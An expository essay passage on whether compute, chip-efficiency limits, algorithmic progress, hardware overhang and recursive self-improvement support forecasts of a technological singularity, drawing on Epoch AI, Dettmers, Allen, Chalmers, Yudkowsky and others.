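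Data centres don't show the slowdown yet. Builders now finish gigawatt sites in about two years, and xAI built its first Colossus site in 122 days. Epoch AI found that since mid-2024 the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten. One possible early sign of a slowdown is Meta's Hyperion site, which should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at the largest site in November 2026. That would be a 2.5-fold rise in 14 months, less than the fourfold rise the trend would give, but another site may be larger by then.

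Power could become a tighter constraint. In a white paper quoted by Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4–16 gigawatts. The largest sites now draw about one gigawatt. If that doubled every ten months, a single site would reach 16 gigawatts in early 2030. But large American power plants, most of them under one gigawatt, have taken two to six years to build.

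Chip factories take the longest to build. TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, whereas a $300 billion investment might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips. Factory equipment takes 12–18 months to arrive, and an American factory takes about two and a half years to build once it has its permits. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory, almost all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and these companies have to build their own factories. A memory shortage can therefore delay AI chips even when TSMC has made enough processors.

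### How soon will growth slow?

Most published estimates put the slowdown in training compute growth between 2027 and 2030. In its 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for one or two more years, because developers could shift computing power from other uses to training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, converted OpenAI's spending forecasts into computing power and found a slightly later date, with growth continuing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slowing.

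*Slowdown After 2028*, a post on a discussion site, argues that funding can't sustain the pace of growth in training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, growth would depend mainly on cheaper chips, and repeating this decade's increase would take until about 2050.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic and concludes that all the main trends can continue to 2030. It lists a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons the trends might break. Automated research could instead push growth above the trend. The report conflicts less with the essay on lead times than it seems to, because the report is about what is feasible and the essay is about what cautious investors will do.

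A developer can expand its training runs faster than the world's supply of computing grows, but only for a limited time. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so it can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share. Sales of computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year and the largest training runs fivefold, so the ratio between them doubles every year. OpenAI's share could double only about three times before it was using every AI chip in the world. It could also devote more of its computing to a single run. Longer runs account for a 1.4-fold annual gain, but Epoch AI thinks developers are unlikely to let runs last much more than a year. Without that gain, the fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold.

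### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

If budgets stop growing, progress in computing depends on better chips, and the main difficulty in improving them is now moving data rather than doing arithmetic. To multiply two numbers, a chip must first bring them to the multiplier along wires, and charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length and to the square of the voltage. Hennessy's January 2026 lecture, *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, lists the energy each operation uses. The table restates his figures relative to one multiplication.

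| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers | 1 |
| Fetch data from the nearest on-chip memory | 3 |
| Fetch data from the furthest on-chip memory | 27 |
| Fetch data from a separate memory chip | 350–700 |

Miniaturisation has reduced the energy needed to switch a transistor more than the energy needed to charge a given length of wire. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found from industry roadmaps that charging a centimetre of wire takes about as much energy as it did in 2007 if the voltage is the same.

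Memory is also too slow to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy. An H100 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but its memory can deliver only about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers a second. Unless the chip does about 590 operations with each number it fetches, its arithmetic units sit idle part of the time. A language model writing a reply for one user fetches every parameter once per token and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so it reaches about 0.3% of the chip's peak speed. Companies get around this by answering many users at once, which lets the chip use each fetched parameter for all of them.

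Training reuses numbers much more, but a different delay limits it. Each training step has to wait for the result of the previous one, and signals take time to pass between chips, so beyond some point adding chips can't make a run finish sooner. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calls this the "latency wall" and treats it as one of four possible constraints on training, along with power, chip manufacturing and data.

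### How much efficiency conventional chips have left

Ho and colleagues estimated the most operations a conventional chip could ever do per joule of energy. They started from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists confirmed the limit experimentally in 2012, according to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021).

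A real transistor needs more than the minimum energy, or heat would randomly flip its bits. Ho and colleagues therefore gave each quantity a range, from the best they thought possible to a modest improvement on today's chips.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy to switch a transistor | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Transistors switched, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Average length of wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
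| Capacitance of the wire | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The energy of an operation is the energy used by the switches plus that used by the wires. Leakage is negligible because newer transistor designs leak far less. Repeated random sampling from these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation takes roughly 16 times as much energy, so the limit for those is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the true figure could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

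A 200-fold gain is nearly eight doublings. The energy efficiency of GPUs had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that rate it would reach the limit in about 2044. Recent progress looks faster. If computing at the largest sites doubles every seven months and their power every ten months, computing per watt is growing about 43% a year and would reach the limit in about 2038.

The energy limit also caps how cheap computing can become. An H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Free hardware would therefore make an operation about 11 times cheaper, and reaching the efficiency limit would make it another 200 times cheaper, for a total reduction of about 2,200 times from 2023. With price-performance growing 49% a year, chips would reach this limit in the early 2040s, unless electricity became much cheaper.

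This applies only to conventional chips. Ho and colleagues left out circuits that compute with light, circuits that compute inside memory, and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy of each switch instead of losing it as heat. Kurzweil would call any of these a new paradigm.

### Have chips already stopped improving?

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, whose research helped AI models run on less hardware, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that hardware improvements will soon run out. He wrote that GPUs stopped improving in performance per cost in about 2018, and that later gains came from features designers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and number formats that shrank from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. His own research suggests that going below 4 bits brings trade-offs instead of clear gains. He expected improvements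 in how chips work together in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

He combined this with a general claim that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. When chips were improving exponentially, AI developers could meet that need at a roughly steady cost. Now the cost has to grow exponentially, so he expected scaling to last "maybe one, maybe two more years".

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his case, leading training runs used only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and systems that run finished models often used less than 10%. Fu also argued that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so their performance was weak evidence of what clusters of more than 100,000 new chips could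 produce.

Fu is right about the waste, and engineers have begun to reduce it. For example, Nvidia's Rubin CPX system runs the memory-heavy part of answering a question on one set of chips and the arithmetic-heavy part on another. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that this gets more work out of the hardware without raising its peak speed. But better utilisation is a one-off gain too. Going from 20% to 100% would multiply useful training compute by five, which is one year's growth at the current rate.

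Computing per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, even without counting gains from narrower number formats. This is evidence against Dettmers's claim that it had already peaked. He could answer that most of the growth came in one jump, with the Blackwell chips. But one-off features have kept computing per dollar rising for years after his claimed peak, much as a succession of S-curves did before.

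Dettmers also suspected that Google's Gemini model of late 2025 marked the start of a plateau. The models of 2026 do not support this. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since models began to reason at length in late 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't. But the rise has been linear while training compute grew exponentially, which is the relationship Dettmers described. So far, the evidence supports his general principle better than his timetable, which has another year to run.

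Fu and Dettmers disagree less about what AI can do. In their January debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), Fu said that AI agents could already help with the very hard job of writing GPU software, and Dettmers argued that people should use agents or be left behind. The claim in Dettmers's title also covers more than chips, because he counts physical work as part of general intelligence. A limit on robots would not prevent AI from matching humans at intellectual work.

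### The ultimate limits

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy *E* to change state at most 2*E*/πħ times a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd's paper *Ultimate physical limits to computation* sets *E* to all the energy in the mass, *mc*², which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The machine would look like "a small piece of the Big Bang" and have a temperature of about a billion degrees.

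Nobody could build a computer that reaches Lloyd's limit, but more realistic bounds are still far above current hardware. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers Lloyd's figure by three to nine orders of magnitude, and puts the limit for a computer made of ordinary atomic nuclei at 10³⁹ operations a second. A current AI chip performs about 10¹⁵. Closing that gap would take 80 doublings, or 120 years at one doubling every 18 months.

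Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Lloyd's claim that Moore's law, defined as a doubling every 18 months, can't last past 2250. A looser bound, based on all the computing any civilisation could do in an expanding universe, limits it to 600 years. DeepMind concluded that such distant limits would not meaningfully affect when highly capable AI arrives. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also judged it "very unlikely" that fundamental physics would block explosive economic growth this century.

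### Do finite limits rule out a singularity?

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later turned to brain research, has argued that self-improving machines would eventually reach the limit of how large and fast computers can be, so self-improvement would only bring us to the same point a little sooner. This is a good argument against infinite growth, but Kurzweil writes in the *Singularity is Near Epilogue* that his singularity does not involve infinite computation, and neither Vinge's version nor Good's requires it.

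A ceiling limits how far computing can grow, but it has little effect on when computing passes a much lower level. Suppose computing doubles every two years at first, follows an S-curve, and has to grow 1,000-fold to reach some threshold.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| 10,000 | 20.2 |
| 2,000 | 21.9 |
| 1,100 | 26.8 |
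| 900 | never |

A ceiling on growth hardly changes when growth reaches a threshold, unless the ceiling is less than about twice that threshold. Draughts (checkers) is an example. Roman Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) mentions it as a game with an absolute ceiling, because a program that plays perfectly can't improve. A program won the world title in 1994, 13 years before programmers solved the game.

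*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this reasoning to two thresholds, human-level AI and superintelligence. It defines headroom as the computing power available when the software for human-level AI would be ready, divided by the computing power that such AI needs. With a headroom of 8, hardware delays neither threshold. With 2, it delays only superintelligence, and with 0.75 it delays both. These values are assumed, not measured, but they show how a hardware limit can delay superintelligence without delaying human-level AI.

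Tight budgets and slow construction reduce the rate of growth even below any physical ceiling, so they delay every threshold that developers have not yet reached. A slowdown in 2028 therefore matters far more for forecasts of human-level AI than Lloyd's limit does.

Kurzweil's 2045 is an exception because his threshold is so high. It requires each year's new computers to perform a combined 10³⁵ calculations a second. At the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips, running them would take 2 × 10¹⁹ watts, over a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even at Landauer's minimum, with one bit erased per calculation, they would need about 290 terawatts, or about 15 times the world's current energy use. Reversible circuits could in principle avoid most of that energy use, but nobody yet makes such processors in quantity.

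## Hardware and software as sources of AI progress

If finding the right software is the hard part of building AI, a forecast based on hardware trends could give the wrong date even if computing power grows as predicted. Critics raised this objection against Kurzweil in 2010 and 2011, just before neural networks began to improve quickly, so there are now about fifteen years of evidence to judge it by.

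### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that a singularity might happen one day, but not by 2045. Their central claim, reprinted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), was that the necessary software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", which researchers had barely begun to acquire.

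Allen and Greaves also expected understanding of the brain to come more and more slowly, because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. They called this the "complexity brake". A memory chip repeats the same few elements billions of times, but they held that evolution had refined every circuit in the brain individually. The economist Arnold Kling quoted the passage in *The Complexity Brake* and thought the same was true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers replied that a new theory sometimes ends the slowdown, as Newton's did.

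AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides the argument into three routes to the software: understanding the brain, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none would succeed by 2045. They argued against copying by pointing out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate how it flies, an analogy Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* also uses. They also said that AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch and wasn't improving exponentially.

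AI Impacts objected that the essay never measures how much work remains or how fast researchers are progressing, so it can't support a claim about a particular year. Kurzweil's argument lacks the same measurements.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design can't contain more information than the genome. He put the relevant part of the genome at tens of millions of bytes. Since the brain has about 100 trillion connections, he concluded that most of its structure must consist of repeated patterns.

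This is a good answer to the claim about unique circuits, but it is weak evidence about timing, because a short description can be very hard to find. A twenty-character password takes twenty bytes to write down, but guessing it could take longer than the age of the universe.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but considered software, not hardware, the main bottleneck. On this view, researchers have to find the right algorithms, and faster chips don't provide them. This objection is simpler than Allen and Greaves's because it doesn't require their further claim that the algorithms must come from a theory of the brain.

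### Building AI without a theory of the brain

Allen and Greaves turned out to be wrong about that further claim. In deep learning, developers write a fairly short program that adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until its predictions improve. They don't need to know in advance how the finished network will solve a problem, and often they can't explain it afterwards. By late 2026 such networks were settling open mathematical questions, while neuroscience still had no general theory of cognition. The complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but AI developers mostly avoided it.

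Allen and Greaves could still be right about the date. AI hadn't clearly reached human level in 2026, and someone could argue that fixing its remaining weaknesses in reliability and judgement requires the kind of understanding they had in mind. But they argued that advanced software in general had to wait for brain science, and that has proved wrong for a large range of intellectual work.

Kurzweil was closer to right about whether AI depends on understanding the brain. His reply said that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, and that both brains and AI systems get much of their information from experience. This fairly describes deep learning. But he still expected brain research to speed up AI by supplying methods, and it has supplied few of the important ones since.

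Chalmers was right that algorithms mattered. The Transformer, a 2017 network design that relates all the words in a passage to one another at once, underlies nearly all language models. But it is a general method rather than a design for a mind, and most of its benefit came as developers trained it with increasing amounts of computing power.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a network's performance from the size of its training run. For language models, performance is usually measured by loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower loss is better. A loss of 3.9 corresponds to a typical probability of 2%, and a loss of 1.9 to 15%.

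In its simplest form, the law is

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *aC*^(−α)

where *C* is training compute, *a* is a constant, and *L*₀ is a floor that no amount of computing removes, because text is never fully predictable. In experiments with small models, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used a floor of 1.9 and measured an α of 0.093. Suppose a model with those values has a loss of 3.9, which is 2.0 above the floor, and its developer uses ten times as much computing.

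1. The part above the floor shrinks by a factor of 10^(−0.093) = 0.81.
2. It falls from 2.0 to 1.6.
3. The loss falls from 3.9 to 3.5.

Halving the part of a model's loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times as much computing (2^(1/α), with α = 0.093). If training compute grows fivefold a year, that takes 4.6 years. The result depends heavily on α. Researchers who used different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens measured an α of 0.154, which requires only a 90-fold increase.

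Scaling laws are the best evidence that general methods improve predictably with more computing power. They don't show when a singularity would happen, because they predict a model's loss, and nobody knows what loss a model needs to run a company or a laboratory.

### Inputs and abilities grow on different scales

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, used the ratings of chess programs to show how much the choice of scale matters. The ratings rose in a straight line, which looks disappointing next to the exponential growth in computing behind it and suggests that a machine with exponentially growing resources might improve only at a steady rate.

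Chess ratings are logarithmic, though. A player who is 400 points ahead should score ten points for every one that the opponent scores. Suppose each doubling of computing adds 60 points. At 38% growth a year, the average for chess programs, computing rises about 16,000-fold in thirty years. That is 14 doublings, or 840 points, and odds of about 126 to 1 against the program of thirty years earlier. (Better programming supplied part of the real gain, so the chart doesn't isolate the effect of hardware.)

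Neither rating points nor odds of winning is the correct scale for intelligence in general. But steady improvement can still cross a threshold, as it did when chess programs overtook the world champion in 1997. Felten's example is therefore a better argument against a sudden intelligence explosion than against the arrival of human-level AI.

Sandberg (2010) wrote in *Why early singularities are softer* that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He concluded that better software often brought bigger jumps than better hardware. That may be so, but a billionfold increase is only 30 doublings. If ability grows with the logarithm of computing power, we should expect a modest improvement in machine intelligence even when hardware matters a great deal.

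### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and calculating how much less computing newer methods need to reach it. In image recognition, where Cotra got her estimate, the computing needed to match a famous 2012 network fell 44-fold by 2019, or by a factor of 1.7 a year.

For language models, the usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. They compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and separated the effect of a model's date from that of its size and training data. They found that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8-fold a year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

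Newer models also tend to be larger, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from their being newer. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could cut the total by about a factor of ten, which would make the yearly gain about 2.2-fold.

The price of running models, as opposed to training them, provides a separate check. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running models on standard tests between April 2024 and October 2025. They kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, then fitted the logarithm of price to score and date. The price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year.

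Some of that fall in price came from competition and cheaper chips. To exclude the effect of competition, the study looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can run, so sellers can't charge much above cost. To exclude the effect of cheaper chips, it divided by the fall in hardware prices. It attributed the remaining fall, a factor of about three a year, to better algorithms.

Estimates of how fast the price of a given level of AI performance is falling are very uncertain. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of the highest scores on a test of graduate-level science questions fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. For software engineering, the paper had just 21 prices, too few to rule out that there had been no progress. Epoch AI gives a range of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and reported in October 2026 that the price of a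 given performance was falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology. Yet the total bill for running the tests in *The Price of Progress* stayed flat or rose, because developers mostly used their efficiency gains to build larger models that reasoned at greater length, rather than to spend less.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates treat algorithmic efficiency as a single multiplier, which assumes that a method that halves the computing needed in a small run also halves it in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by training small language models, removing improvements from a decade of progress one at a time, and measuring how much more computing the older version needed to reach the same loss.

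Most improvements were small. Together with the switch to the Transformer, the tested changes gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the main type of language network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time brought the total to about 76-fold, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

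The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 7.9-fold in the smallest comparison to 29-fold in a larger one and about 77-fold at the scale of leading models in 2017. Extrapolating to a 2023 run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives a 352-fold gain from switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found one other improvement whose benefit grows with scale, the 2022 discovery that developers should enlarge the training data as fast as the network. It gives little benefit in a small run and a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale.

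Those two changes and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else multiply to a total gain of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. A developer limited to small runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

The measured yearly rate of software progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose developers invented nothing new and trained the same modern networks with more computing power each year. Efficiency relative to an LSTM would still rise 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger scale, but efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer would not rise at all. A forecaster who extrapolated the 63% figure would therefore be extrapolating the growth of computing power.

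The 352-fold figure is also extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. A small error in the slopes therefore becomes a large error at 2023 scale. Few researchers have looked for the best way to train large LSTMs, so the comparison may overstate the Transformer's advantage. The study ends in 2023, before models that reason at length. One estimate equates the gain from such reasoning with about a tenfold increase in training compute, but these models cost much more to run.

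Still, it gives a rough estimate of how much hardware can substitute for an idea. If nobody had invented the Transformer, developers would have needed 352 times as much compute for the same result in 2023. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that would have taken another 3.6 years. If training compute had grown only as fast as chips get cheaper, even at the higher rate of 49% a year, the delay would have been about 15 years.

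### Why the two sources are hard to separate

A forecaster can still try to divide progress between the sources. The next table multiplies the growth in training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which ranges from 2.1-fold a year to the 3.5-fold that Whitfill and colleagues inferred from AI agents' performance. It calculates each source's share by comparing the logarithms of the two rates.

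| Source | Growth a year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.37–1.49 times | 11–17% |
| Bigger budgets, longer runs, better use of chips | 3.4–3.6 times | 42–55% |
| Better algorithms | 2.1–3.5 times | 32–44% |

On these figures, the largest source of progress is mostly spending, which neither Kurzweil's curve nor Chalmers's bottleneck describes. The division is only approximate, because the rates come from different years and the last row includes gains that developers would not have had without the first two. Yudkowsky treated knowledge as reducing the computing a mind requires. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, computing also determines how much a given piece of knowledge helps.

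Researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. They try an idea on small networks, then on larger ones, where many ideas fail. Conversely, a method that looks mediocre in a small trial might be the best one at a hundred times the scale, and a laboratory without the hardware would never discover this. A shortage of computing power could therefore slow the invention of algorithms as well as their use.

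The strength of this effect is hard to estimate from past data because computing, research staff and efficiency all grew at fairly steady rates. The same problem kept Nagy and colleagues from telling Moore's law and Wright's law apart. A long pause in the growth of computing while research continued would be informative, but there hasn't been one.

Hardware and software gains are also hard to separate when it comes to running AI. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running AI agents, which exceeds the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing power by a factor of about 1.8. That difference can't simply be attributed to algorithms, because faster memory can produce such a gain, and so can software that schedules the work better.

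### What slower computing growth would do to the dates

If better algorithms depend on computing, a slowdown in computing slows AI progress both directly and by delaying better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues calculated the size of the combined effect using a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR records how long people take to complete various software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds on half its attempts. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

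In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. Efficiency improves through experiments that use computing *E*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

The second equation is Jones's model of research, in which β measures how much harder ideas become to find and λ allows for duplicated effort. When *E* grows steadily, *A* settles into growth λ/β times as fast. If training and experiments each keep their share of total computing, then

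growth of *Y* = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of computing

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when *AC* rises by 1%. Because the time horizon and computing both grew at constant rates in the past, γ must have been constant too. Halving the growth of computing therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. The doubling time would go from 7 months to 14, and a 64-fold rise would take seven years instead of three and a half.

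Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to check whether γ is constant. The models within each family use different amounts of computing but nearly the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model had used its computing. The test covered only two families, and the line flattened slightly at the top.

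If growth slows after 2028 as OpenAI's spending forecasts imply, the projected arrival of agents that complete month-long tasks half the time moves from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because that milestone is further off, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after growth has slowed.

These delays are probably near the upper end for a slowdown of that size, because the model assumes that experimental computing is the only input to better algorithms. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour. If labour and computing matter equally for research, λ/β is 1, and labour keeps growing at its old rate, halving the growth of computing slows progress to about 63% of its old rate instead of 50%. The loss could be smaller still if AI systems supply rapidly growing amounts of research labour.

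A slowdown also delays later forecast dates more than earlier ones. If progress halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due in mid-2028 slips by six months, one due in mid-2030 by two and a half years, and one due at the start of 2035 by seven years. The first two dates are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's respective medians for the automated coder in the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026. The same slowdown could therefore move Lifland's date five times as far as Kokotajlo's, except to the extent that their model already allows for a slowdown. Gundlach and colleagues criticise *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write, for assuming that training efficiency improves smoothly regardless of growth in computing power. If most efficiency gains appear only at larger scales, that assumption makes the scenario's dates too early whenever this growth slows.

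There was no sign of such a slowdown in late 2026. Epoch AI reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on Epoch's index of AI abilities, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. This doesn't count against the forecast, since the projected slowdown is still more than a year away.

### Hardware overhang

If the software for human-level AI arrives late, the transition could be faster. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what would happen if the software took much longer than the usual hardware argument assumes. The version they started from allows two decades for the software and puts human-level AI before 2060.

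Sandberg explains in a post that some discoveries have to come one after another, because researchers can't design the next experiment until they have the result of the last. In that case, 10,000 people working for a year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten years, and neither cheap hardware nor more staff helps much.

If the software for human-level AI comes early, the first such AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They won't be able to run many copies, and further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If the software instead comes twenty years after the hardware for one such AI becomes affordable, and computing per dollar doubles every two years, the same money will buy enough hardware to run 1,024 copies immediately. Computing power that accumulates before the software exists is called a hardware overhang, and it could make an intelligence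 explosion rapid and sharp. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

He considered a late, sharp singularity more dangerous because societies would be unprepared, developers would have little time to make the machines safe, and whoever came first would have a strong incentive to cut corners. He mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution but doubted that anyone would want to.

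The argument holds for software that people write and then run, but trained networks weaken the contrast between early and late because training takes far more computing than running. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 100 days needs hardware delivering about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If one copy of the finished model uses 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, as in Cotra's estimate for a leading model, the same hardware can run almost three million copies. Chips use less of their peak speed when running models than when training them, so the true number might be several hundred thousand. Even an AI that its developers can only just afford to train therefore comes with a hardware overhang.

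Estimates based on the world's total stock of chips are larger. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of fast memory to estimate that the computing capacity produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones, although slow data centre construction could delay them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the same reasoning to research, arguing that soon after AI can do the work of AI researchers, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

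Since 2012 developers have found profitable uses for more computing at every stage, and the largest training runs now strain the budgets of some of the richest companies in the world. This has prevented the kind of overhang Shulman and Sandberg had in mind, in which powerful hardware lies idle for decades until someone has the right idea. If one more idea is missing, today's much larger stock of chips would make its effect more abrupt. But Sandberg's reason for expecting late software also limits what an overhang can do. If discoveries have to come one after another, ten times as many people can't do ten years' research in one, and a million copies of an AI researcher would face the same difficulty. Running each copy faster would shorten the thinking between experiments, but not the experiments themselves.

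## AI that speeds up chip and software research

Human researchers produced the historical trends in chips and software. If AI takes over their work, each advance can speed up the research that leads to the next, and extrapolating from the old trends is no longer reliable. This is the feedback loop in Good's intelligence explosion. Its effect on a forecast depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, and on how long each improvement takes to help produce the next.

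### Doublings that take two years, one year, six months

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the simplest version of the argument in a 1996 essay, which Papworth (2005) quotes in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. He assumes that computing speed doubles every two years. If the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve, each doubling takes two years of their subjective time. Computers therefore double in speed two years after AI matches human researchers. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one calendar year and the one after that takes six months.

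The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, at which point computing speed would be infinite. After three years computers are only four times as fast, and the rest of the growth comes in the fourth year. A physical limit would therefore make little difference to the timing. If growth stopped after eight doublings, a 256-fold gain, those doublings would take 3.98 years, compared with 16 years at the old pace.

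The series makes several assumptions:

1. AI does all the work of chip research, including what people now do by hand in laboratories and factories.
2. It moves to each new generation of chips at once, and a chip that is twice as fast makes it think twice as fast.
3. Experiments, construction and deliveries speed up as much as thinking does.
4. The tenth doubling takes no more thought than the first.
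5. Chips are nowhere near a physical limit.

The assumption about thinking speed has become less plausible since 1996. Chips have improved mostly by doing more things at once, so a better chip often runs more copies of an AI model without making any one copy much faster.

Yudkowsky calculated a date of 2021 from the computing speeds of the time, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. By 2021, supercomputers had passed several published estimates of the brain's speed, but no AI could take over chip research. The prediction failed because the software was missing, so his series of ever-shorter doubling times, which starts once AIs do the research, remains untested.

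### Using faster computers and running on them

Chip engineers already design chips on computers, but Yudkowsky (2008) suggested in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that this feedback had only a small effect on Moore's law. He guessed that the doubling time would rise from 18 months to 19 if Intel's engineers had only machines from 1998, and fall to 17 if they had sealed machines from 2018 that they could use but not study. He reasoned that the speed of their computers wasn't what held the engineers back.

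A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would connect many old machines and pay somewhat more, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. He had no inside knowledge of Intel, so his figures of 17 and 19 are guesses. The history of chip research gives them some support, because the work took more and more effort even as the engineers' computers became far better.

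He then supposed that the engineers themselves ran on the chips they made. If *y* is the subjective time that has passed and computing speed grows as e^*y*, then

d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*

and the solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), reaches infinity at the finite date *C*. Chips from six doublings in the future would barely help the real Intel, but they would make these engineers work 64 times as fast. Even a ten-year stall in chip technology would last them only about two months. Yudkowsky stressed that the scenario was unrealistic, partly because it considers only faster minds and leaves out smarter ones.

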